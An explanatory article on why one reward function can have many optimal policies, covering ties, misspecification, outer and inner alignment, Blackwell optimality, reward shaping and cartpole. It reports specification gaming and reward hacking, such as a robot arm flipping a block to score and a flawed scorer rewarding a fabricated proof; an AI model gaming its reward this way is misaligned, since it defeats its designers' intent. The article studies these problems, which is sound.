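# Why one reward function can have many optimal policies, and what that means for outer alignment

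## Rewards, policies and what the designer wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that someone writes, or fits to human judgements, to represent the task. Very different behaviours can earn the same top score under one reward function, and the person who wrote it may welcome some and strongly object to others. AI safety researchers discuss, under the name of outer alignment, whether such a function still counts as a good statement of what its author wanted.

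### States, actions, reward and return

The learner is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each new state, given the old state and the action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

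The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, so "search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot.

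Some tasks fall into episodes, separate runs that each come to an end and start afresh: a game of chess, a trip through a maze, one attempt at balancing a pole on a moving cart (the task known as cartpole). The office robot just carries on. Over an endless task the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so the usual practice is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return is the resulting sum, and the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

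$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything left to chance: the starting state, the transitions, and any random choices in the policy itself. In an episodic task the rewards after the end count as zero, and $\gamma$ can be 1.

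To apply the formula, suppose a search brings in 2 cans per step on average and a wait brings in 1, a search on a high battery has a 50% chance of running the battery low, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that always waits has an expected return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. For a robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, let $v_h$ and $v_l$ be the expected returns from the high and low states. Recharging earns nothing and takes one step, so $v_l=0.9\,v_h$. Searching gives $v_h=2+0.9\,(0.5\,v_h+0.5\,v_l)$, and solving the two equations gives $v_h\approx13.8$. If a search on a low battery has a 40% chance of ending in a rescue, no other policy does better.

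A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Sutton and Barto use a slightly stricter definition, which requires the policy to do at least as well as every other policy from every state, including states the agent may never reach from where it starts. Under either definition, a task with finitely many states, actions and rewards has at least one optimal policy and can have many.

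The optimal policies depend on the discount factor as well as the rewards. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives a small example. An agent stands at a fork between two loops, each of which takes two steps and leads back to the fork. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. The right loop gives 0 and then 2. One trip round the left loop is therefore worth 1 and one trip round the right loop is worth $2\gamma$, so left is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and right is better when it is above. At exactly 0.5 the loops are worth the same, so every policy is optimal, whether it always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin.

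### The objective, the reward function and the behaviour

Talk about "what the AI is trying to do" can blur three things: what the designer wants, what the reward function scores and what the trained policy does. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that illustrates the difference. The designer wanted a red Lego block to sit on top of a blue one. The reward function measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The trained policy flipped the red block over so that its bottom face pointed up.

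Formal work usually represents the designer's objective separately from the agent's reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences, and the agent optimises a proxy $\hat r$ that only approximates it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise distinguishes the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which learns from the reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds, each with a visible reward function and a "performance function", hidden from the agent, that represents what the designers want.

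This is a convenient idealisation. Outside a test world nobody has the hidden function written down, and Leike and colleagues add that even the human designer has no access to it. A reward function also may not be able to express the designer's full objective. Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some orderings of policies cannot be reproduced by any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

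Experts often write reward functions that don't fully capture their objective. Knox reports a user study in which reinforcement learning specialists wrote rewards for a simulated agent that had to manage both hunger and thirst. Of these specialists, 53% submitted a reward function with optimal policies that did the task badly when food and water were 15 steps apart.

The step from reward function to behaviour is also unreliable, because training rarely finds an optimal policy. A program can also collect plenty of reward while acting badly in situations it seldom meets. Sutton and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, an exceptionally skilled backgammon program that may choose bad moves in a large fraction of all possible positions because those positions never come up against expert opponents.

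### Ties and reversals

A reward function can depart from the designer's objective in two ways.

*Under-specification* is a tie in reward between policies that the designer would rank differently. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and no other reward. A policy that steers around people has the same return as one that bumps into them if both collect the same number of cans at the same times.

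A reward function is *misspecified* when it gives a higher score to a policy that the designer ranks lower. In Knox's example, a driving reward gives +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that crashes after four good steps scores 3, and a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0, although the designer ranks the parked car higher.

The driving example is close to real practice. Knox and his colleagues collected published reward functions for autonomous driving and compared the return for a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to the destination with the return for staying parked. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison.

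Even if a reward function ranks individual outcomes correctly, it can still be misspecified, because training maximises average return. If a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, the outcomes are in the order anyone would choose. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, which is higher than the return from staying parked. The reward is therefore misspecified if the designer would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash.

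Leaving something out of the reward can produce ties, reversals or both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares that value with two incomplete rewards, one that counts only the attic and the bedroom and one that counts only the attic.

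| Rooms cleaned | Value to the owner | Reward counting attic and bedroom | Reward counting attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the kitchen as well doesn't change the score, though it matters to the owner. These two policies tie, but no choice of rooms scores higher than one that is better for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic (reward 1, value 1) outscores one that cleans just the other two rooms (reward 0, value 2). Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" when they rank at least two policies in opposite orders like this. The attic-only reward also has a tie for the highest score, because cleaning only the attic earns as much as cleaning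 all three rooms.

The attic-and-bedroom column has no reversals only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can clean a room with some probability, reversals appear there too. Cleaning only the attic, with certainty, has an expected reward of 1 and a value of 1. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen always has an expected reward of 0.9 and a value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a reward function either ranks policies exactly as the true one does, or one of the two is constant, or the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. So among all policies, almost every imperfect reward is misspecified somewhere. Differences among the *optimal* policies can be much simpler. Here, every policy with the top score of 2 cleans both the attic and the bedroom, and they differ only in how often they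 clean the kitchen.

Usage of the terms varies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language and multimodal models, counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the designer's ordering, whether through a tie or a reversal. In its example of several behaviours sharing one score, a flawed scoring method can give a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument exactly the same reward. Even the Lego block example, which Krakovna and colleagues present as misspecification, is close to a tie. If the two blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of a flipped red block ends up about as high as that of a red block stacked on the blue one, but flipping is easier and the reward starts to arrive sooner.

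Better training affects the two faults differently. With a reversal, a stronger learning algorithm makes matters worse because it is more likely to find the high-scoring policy that nobody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about even slight misspecification. With a tie, the reward favors neither policy, so something other than the reward determines which one training produces.

Many ties are harmless. If the office has two corridors of equal length and nobody cares which one the robot takes, the reward should score them equally. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result rather than the method, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game. Following this advice deliberately creates ties between all the methods that reach the result equally well, and leaves room for good solutions the designer would never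 have thought of. But designers are seldom indifferent between all of these methods. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and Leike and colleagues observe that a designer who rewards only moving the box implicitly expresses indifference about the vase.

A small addition to the reward function can turn that kind of indifference into a preference for the policy the designer doesn't want. In one of Leike and colleagues' test worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and the short route leaves the box where nobody can move it back. The reward function has no term for the box, but it subtracts 1 for every time step, so the longer route, which keeps the move reversible, scores strictly lower.

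### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard names for the two gaps. Outer alignment is agreement between the objective programmers specify for training and the goal they intend. Inner alignment is agreement between that specified objective and the trained system's own objective. The second term applies when the trained system itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective.

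Their illustration of an inner failure also involves a tie. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and in training every door happens to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so both policies are optimal there and training does not favor either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two policies behave differently, and only heading for doors is still optimal.

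The one-sentence definition of outer alignment leaves a lot unspecified. Knox looked for a precise version, found none and wrote his own, which requires the problem given to the learning algorithm to be aligned whether or not the solution turns out to be. When a reward function has more than one optimal policy, the meaning of "agreement" is unclear because it depends on how many of those policies must be acceptable. For example, the reward function for the can-collecting robot whose bumps don't slow it down meets the definition if one acceptable optimal policy is enough, but not if all of them must be acceptable.

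## Finding every policy that is optimal for a reward

Nobody can check outer alignment without knowing which policies are optimal, whether it requires just one of them to be acceptable or all of them. For a problem with finitely many states and actions and known transitions, a short calculation finds every optimal policy.

A robot is in a building with two corridors, left and right, that lead to the same goal. Each route takes three steps, from the start to the corridor's first square, then to its second square, then to the goal, where the episode ends. The robot can also spend a step waiting on any square, including the start. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

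### The Q* test

The calculation uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $s'$ is the state that follows. A computer can solve this by setting every value to zero and applying the right-hand side over and over until the numbers settle. For the corridors it is quicker to work backwards. On the last square before the goal, carrying on is worth 1. One square earlier it is worth 0.9, and at the start each turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting delays everything by one step, so it is worth 0.9 times the best value on that square.

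| State | Action | $Q^*$ | Highest in that state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go left | 0.81 | Yes |
| Start | Go right | 0.81 | Yes |
| Start | Wait | 0.729 | No |
| First square of either corridor | Carry on | 0.9 | Yes |
| First square of either corridor | Wait | 0.81 | No |
| Second square of either corridor | Carry on | 1 | Yes |
| Second square of either corridor | Wait | 0.9 | No |

A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only the actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. In this example, such a policy must keep going in the corridors but can turn either way at the start.

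To see why the test works, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$. The gap $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent loses by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, shows that a policy's total shortfall is the expected sum of these losses along its path. Hidajat's version is for costs over a fixed number of steps. For discounted rewards it becomes

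$$J^*-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

where $J^*$ is the highest possible expected return. The proof is a cancellation. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, so each $V^*$ term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the optimal value at the start and the policy's own return remain. If a policy uses only the highest-valued actions, every loss is zero and so is the shortfall. If it gives any other action even a small probability in some state, it falls short from that state.

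A policy can also choose randomly between tied actions. A robot that goes left 30% of the time and right 70% of the time still gets a return of 0.81, because both turns are optimal. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, in general, the set of optimal policies is exactly the set of weighted averages (the convex hull) of the optimal deterministic policies. So if at least two deterministic policies are optimal, there are infinitely many optimal policies.

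Averaging can lower the return when the policies are optimal from the start but not from every state. Suppose one policy always goes left at the start, but would wait forever on the first square of the right corridor. Another always goes right and keeps moving. Both return 0.81. If the robot averages their action probabilities in each state, it goes right half the time, and on the first square it then waits or moves on with equal probability at each step. Its return drops to about 0.77. If it instead tosses one coin at the start of the episode and follows the chosen policy throughout, its return stays at 0.81.

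Adding a square to the right corridor breaks the tie. Going right is now worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and going left is still worth 0.81, so only the left turn passes the test. A policy that goes right with probability $q$ falls short of the optimal value by $0.081q$.

### The geometric picture

The same facts have a geometric form, which uses the occupancy measure. For each state and action, this adds up the discounted probabilities that the agent is in that state and takes that action:

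$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The policy that always goes left has an occupancy measure of 1 for turning left at the start, 0.9 for continuing from the first square, 0.81 for continuing from the second, and 0 for everything else. Only the step into the goal has a reward, so the return is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

The second formula is linear in the occupancy measure, since the return is a sum of the numbers $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ weighted by the rewards. None of these numbers can be negative, and their total for each state must equal the discounted flow into it from the start and from other states. These constraints are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions.

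*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the research paper of the same name, describes this polytope as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that those measures are exactly its corners. The corridor problem has 48 deterministic policies, but its polytope has only 7 corners because many of the policies differ only on squares they never reach. One corner is for waiting at the start forever. Each corridor adds three more, for stopping forever on the first square, stopping forever on the second, and reaching the goal.

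If the solid is turned so that reward increases upwards, the best policies are at its highest part. This part is always a face, which can be a single corner, an edge or something larger. With two three-step routes, it is the edge between the two corners whose policies reach the goal, and the mixtures of left and right fill that edge. A third route of the same length would turn the edge into a triangle. If one of the two routes took four steps, only one corner would be highest.

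Hidajat also groups objectives by the face they select. Each group forms a cone, and changing an objective without leaving its cone keeps the same policies optimal. Raising the reward for arrival from 1 to 1,000 stays within the cone, but adding a reward of 0.001 for turning left removes the right-hand route from the optimal set. The size of a change to the reward is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the optimal policies.

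### Where ties come from

Many ties come from features that the reward ignores. If the right corridor passes a room where people are sleeping, and the reward has no term for noise, both routes still have a return of 0.81. Hidajat imagines a similar tie in a film recommender, between one policy that suggests documentaries and another that suggests romantic comedies. Policies can also tie when the reward includes the feature, if a gain in one place exactly offsets a loss in another.

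Caps and thresholds produce ties between policies even when the reward measures the right thing. If a factory robot gets credit for at most 100 parts a day, a policy that makes 100 good parts ties with one that makes 150. Similarly, if the task is to balance a pole for a fixed number of steps, every policy that keeps the pole up until the end gets the maximum reward.

Language models trained to reason often get a pass-or-fail reward too. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) studies the case where a checking program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, so two models that are right equally often tie, even if one writes far more before answering.

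A policy's return from the start doesn't depend on what it would do in states it never visits. A robot that always turns left gets the same return whatever it would do in the right corridor. Only 2 of the 48 deterministic policies are optimal from every state, but 8 are optimal from the start, because each turn allows four combinations of actions in the unused corridor. The four optimal policies that turn left behave identically as long as episodes begin at the start. If someone sets the robot down on the first square of the right corridor, three of the four never reach the goal.

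The treatment of time can also create ties. With a limit of ten steps and no discount, the robot can wait at the start for seven steps, walk to the goal and still earn the full reward of 1. A discount factor below 1 removes that tie, but a criterion often used for tasks that go on forever creates many more.

### Average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality

Suppose the goal now pays 1 on every step from arrival onwards, and the task never ends. Instead of discounting, a designer can score the robot by its long-run average reward, or gain:

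$$g(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\right]$$

The three-step route has a gain of 1, and so does a route that wanders around the building for 1,000 steps first. Any finite stretch of behaviour has no effect on the average as long as it doesn't change what the agent can do later. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this as the reason policies that are optimal for average reward are arguably not very suitable in practice. Irreversible mistakes still count. If the robot falls down a stairwell and never reaches the goal, its gain is 0.

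Bias is a second score that can distinguish between policies with the same gain. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the long-run average. The three-step route earns 0 twice and then 1 forever, so its bias is −2. A four-step route has a bias of −3, and a route that reaches the goal on step 1,000 has a bias of −999. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

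Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the link between these scores and the discounted return:

$$V_{\gamma}(\pi)=\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+b(\pi)+e(\pi,\gamma)$$

Here $b$ is the bias and $e$ is an error that shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the three-step route has a discounted return of 98.01, and the first two terms give 100 − 2 = 98. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a policy with higher gain has a higher discounted return, and among policies with equal gain, the one with higher bias does. A second paper, *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), presents a training method that optimises the gain first and then the bias.

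Policies can also tie on bias. If one policy earns 2 and then 0, another earns 0 and then 2, and their rewards are identical afterwards, their biases are equal. But with any discount factor below 1, the policy that earns the 2 first has the higher return. Blackwell optimality distinguishes between them by requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor from some critical value up to 1.

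Every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, and *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that such a policy is also optimal for average reward. The discount factors below 1 split into finitely many intervals, and a single policy remains optimal throughout each. In the earlier example of the fork with two loops, the optimal policy changes at 0.5, so the right loop is Blackwell-optimal.

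Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality are points on one scale. For each whole number $n$ from −1 upwards, a policy is $n$-discount optimal if, compared with every other policy and from every state,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{V_{\gamma}(\pi^*)-V_{\gamma}(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^{n}}\ge0$$

Dividing by a higher power of $1-\gamma$ magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish in the limit. Gain optimality is the case $n=-1$, and bias optimality is the case $n=0$. Once $n$ reaches the number of states, the criterion is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

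For the pass-or-fail rewards used with language models, Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, minimises the average number of steps to success. They illustrate this with two policies that always succeed, at different speeds, and a third that is faster but sometimes fails. The table evaluates their formulas with sample numbers.

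| Policy | Return at $\gamma=1$ | Return at $\gamma=0.99$ | Return at $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds, 3.2 steps on average | 1 | 0.978 | 0.614 |
| Always succeeds, 3.8 steps on average | 1 | 0.972 | 0.538 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time, 2 steps | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.720 |

Without discounting, the first two policies tie. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the shorter one better, but 0.8 is too low and makes the unreliable policy best. When Ayoub and colleagues used a discount to train language models on mathematics problems, the responses became substantially shorter and were as accurate as those of models trained without it.

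These refinements only settle ties that involve the timing of rewards. The two three-step corridors deliver the same rewards at the same times, so they tie for every discount factor and both are Blackwell optimal, even though someone is sleeping beside one of them.

### How common exact ties are

If rewards were arbitrary real numbers, exact ties between different patterns of visits would almost never happen. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove the relevant result while studying which behaviours are optimal under most reward functions. Their rewards depend only on the state, so a policy's return is the sum of each state's reward times the discounted number of visits to it. If $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of visits under two policies and $r$ is the list of rewards, the policies tie when

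$$(x-x')\cdot r=0$$

When the lists differ, this equation confines $r$ to a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space of reward functions. A random draw from a continuous distribution lands on that slice with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, there are only finitely many such slices, so with probability 1 the draw lands on none of them and a single pattern of visits is best.

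Even then, the result makes only the pattern of visits unique, so the policy can take any action in states it doesn't visit. Requiring the policy to be optimal from every state removes this freedom, since the argument then applies to each starting state in turn. But this requirement doesn't distinguish between two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. For example, if the robot can carry on silently or while playing music, and the state doesn't record the music, both choices are equally good under any reward that depends only on the state.

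The bigger weakness in the objection is that it assumes every state's reward is a separate random draw. Designers write rules with a few round values, such as 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. The pass-or-fail reward for language models has only two values.

Using a less tidy number for the reward would not by itself break the tie. If the designer picks the reward for arrival at random and gets 0.7318, both corridors return 0.81 × 0.7318. Every reward that depends only on arrival lies on the slice where the corridors are equal. Breaking the tie requires a reward that treats the corridors differently, and that difference may not reflect what the designer cares about.

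A less regular reward, such as a reward model fitted to human judgements, may produce long decimals that almost never match exactly. But breaking a tie by a small amount leaves many near-optimal policies. With an extra reward of 0.001 for turning left, going left returns 0.811 and going right returns 0.81. Going left is now the only optimal route, but going right returns only about 0.12% less. Training that gets within 1% of the maximum could produce either route or any mixture of the two. The extra reward might also favour the corridor the designer likes less.

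According to the shortfall formula, near-optimal policies can differ most in what they do rarely, because rare behaviour lowers the expected return only slightly. In the original two-corridor problem, a robot that does something else entirely in 1% of episodes loses at most 0.0081 of its expected return, even if it never reaches the goal in those episodes.

Changing behaviour near the end of an episode can also reduce the return only slightly. Hidajat considers an undiscounted problem with $H$ steps in which a policy loses a fixed amount $m$ on every step from step $h$ to the end, for a total shortfall of $(H-h+1)m$. If $H$ is 500 and $m$ is 0.01, the shortfall is 5 when the policy loses $m$ on every step, but 0.01 when it does so only on the last step.

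### Rescaling and shaping

Designers often adjust a reward to make learning easier, and several common adjustments can't change which policies are optimal. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Multiplying by 10 raises the return of both corridors from 0.81 to 8.1, so they stay tied. The scale can affect the result if training also adds a bonus for random behaviour, as entropy regularisation does, because a larger scale makes the reward count for more relative to the bonus.

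Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and the agent gets an extra reward for moves towards states with higher potential. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition as

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

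where $R_1$ is the original reward and $R_2$ is the shaped one. Over a whole episode, the added terms are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. In an endless discounted task, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero. Either way, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so all the comparisons between policies stay as they were.

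Suppose the designer tries to use shaping to favour the left corridor, with a potential of 0.5 on its first square and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto that square adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Stepping off it one step later subtracts 0.5, which the discount reduces to 0.45. The robot can't keep the bonus by staying there either. Each step of waiting subtracts 0.05, and over an endless wait the discounted penalties also add up to 0.45. Both routes still have a return of 0.81. The plain reward of 0.001 for turning left did break the tie, because no later step subtracts it.

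Like scaling and shaping, redistributing an action's reward among its possible outcomes leaves the full ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. If a door opens half the time, a reward of 1 for every attempt to open it is equivalent to a reward of 2 when it opens and 0 when it stays shut. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and such redistribution turns one into the other.

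Other changes to the reward alter the scores of suboptimal policies but leave the optimal set the same. Subtracting 0.1 each time the robot waits has this effect, because waiting was already worse than the best action on every square. No optimal policy waits when it begins at the start, so the penalty leaves the two corridors tied.

A reward function can also take many different values and still not favour any policy. In the later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a reward function "trivial" if every policy has the same expected return under it. The shaping terms for the left corridor are trivial if the designer uses them without the reward for arrival. They add or subtract different amounts of reward on different squares, but every policy has a return of 0 from the start.

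Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policies in an endless discounted task, where it is a special case of shaping. It can change them when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. For example, if the robot gets an extra 0.2 on every step until it reaches the goal, taking either corridor returns about 1.35. Waiting at the start forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so waiting is now optimal.

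## Several ways to earn a perfect score at cartpole

The corridor problem has few enough policies to count, but cartpole's can't all be listed because its positions, speeds and angles vary continuously. Its equations of motion are still simple enough to find a large family of optimal policies by hand.

### The task

A cart runs along a straight track with a pole standing on it. A hinge joins the pole to the cart and has no motor, so the only way to keep the pole up is to move the cart underneath it. The best-known version is CartPole-v1 in Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement learning tasks. The documentation page, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, gives these rules:

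| Feature | CartPole-v1 |
|---|---|
| State | Cart position, cart velocity, pole angle, pole angular velocity |
| Actions | Push left or push right, always with the same force |
| Start | A random value between −0.05 and 0.05 for each of the four state variables |
| Reward | 1 for every step, including the step on which the cart or pole fails |
| Failure | Cart more than 2.4 units from the centre, or pole more than 12° from upright |
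| Time limit | 500 steps |

The remaining constants are in the program code, which programmers have copied into other languages. One copy, OCaml's *package fehu*, uses a time step of 0.02 seconds, so 500 steps last 10 seconds. The cart has a mass of 1, the pole has a mass of 0.1 and a length of 1, and each push has a force of 10. Gravity is the usual 9.8, so a unit of distance is effectively a metre.

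The return is the number of steps before the episode ends, and every policy that avoids failure for 10 seconds gets the maximum of 500. Until the cart or pole crosses a failure limit, the reward doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, or on how much the pole wobbles. A policy that lets the pole sway 10° each way scores the same as one that keeps it almost still.

The reward also ignores effort, although effort hardly varies in this version. Both actions push equally hard and the agent can't choose not to push, so policies differ in effort only through how often they change direction. The constant pushing also keeps the cart from coming to rest. Each push changes its velocity by about 0.2 units per second when the pole is upright, so a controller that "holds the centre" actually jitters around it with an average velocity of zero.

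Gymnasium also lists a reward threshold of 475, which people commonly treat as solving the task. A policy that fails halfway through one episode in ten and gets a perfect score in the rest averages exactly 475.

### Why a drifting cart can balance equally well

At each step the program works out the accelerations of the cart and the pole. A version in the Rust programming language on Docs.rs prints the formulas, with a comment that they are the same as Gymnasium's. With the constants filled in, they rearrange to

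$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\ddot\theta=9.8\sin\theta-\ddot x\cos\theta$$

$$1.1\,\ddot x=F+0.05\left(\dot\theta^{2}\sin\theta-\ddot\theta\cos\theta\right)$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $F$ is the push, either 10 or −10. One dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. In the first equation, gravity tips a leaning pole further over, and accelerating the cart towards the side it leans to brings it back.

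Neither equation contains $x$ or $\dot x$. The track has no friction, so a pole on a cart moving at a steady speed behaves exactly like a pole on a stationary cart.

This makes it possible to turn one optimal policy into many. Suppose a controller $\pi_0$ ignores the cart's position, keeps the pole up and holds the cart's average speed at about zero. Subtracting a constant $v$ from the speed before passing it to this controller gives a new one:

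$$\pi_v(\dot x,\theta,\dot\theta)=\pi_0(\dot x-v,\theta,\dot\theta)$$

Suppose two carts have poles with the same angle and angular velocity, but the second cart is moving faster by $v$. If $\pi_0$ controls the first cart and $\pi_v$ controls the second, both get the same push. Their accelerations are then the same, so after one step, and likewise after every later step, the poles still match and the speeds still differ by $v$. The only difference is that the second cart travels an extra $0.02v$ units per step, so it drifts steadily relative to the first.

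The construction needs a controller that ignores the cart's position or measures it from a moving point, because otherwise the controller would keep pulling the cart back. The episode also starts with the cart almost at rest, so $\pi_v$ has to bring it up to speed first. This is like $\pi_0$ recovering from an unwanted velocity of $-v$. When $v$ is 0.2, the required change in velocity is about the effect of one push.

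A cart drifting at $v$ units per second moves $10v$ units in 10 seconds. It starts up to 0.05 units from the centre, so at a speed of 0.23 it ends at most 2.35 units from the centre, leaving 0.05 units for jitter. Every drift speed from −0.23 to 0.23 therefore scores 500, and each gives a different optimal policy. These policies differ in where the cart goes in every episode, unlike policies that differ only in states they never visit. A cart that drifts slightly too fast, at 0.25 units per second, reaches the edge at about step 480, which is still above the usual threshold of 475.

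The cart can do more than drift. If it accelerates steadily at $a$, the pole can balance at an angle $\theta$ where $\tan\theta=a/9.8$. The 12° limit corresponds to an acceleration of about 2.1 units per second squared, so the cart can follow many paths along the track as long as its acceleration stays well below that. For example, it could move 2 units to the right and stay there.

The cart could also rock to and fro. If it moves as $x=A\sin\omega t$, the first equation gives a pole that leans by up to

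$$\frac{A\omega^{2}}{9.8+\tfrac{2}{3}\omega^{2}}$$

radians each way, as long as the angle is small. With swings of 2 units each way and a full cycle every 8 seconds, the lean is about 7°. The cart has a top speed of about 1.6 units per second and uses most of the track. The controller doesn't need a clock, since the cart's position and velocity are enough to work out where it is in the cycle.

The table compares four of these behaviours. Its entries are derived from the rules and equations, not from a simulation, for a controller that closely follows its intended path.

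| Behaviour | Position after 10 seconds | Return over 500 steps | Return over 1,000 steps | Return over endless episodes, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the centre | About 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Parks 2 units to the right | About 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Drifts right at 0.2 units per second | About 2 | 500 | About 600 | 99.76 |
| Rocks 2 units each way | Between −2 and 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

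After 10 seconds the parked cart and the drifting cart are in about the same place. Someone who checked only the score and the final position couldn't tell them apart, although the drifting cart is about to run off the track.

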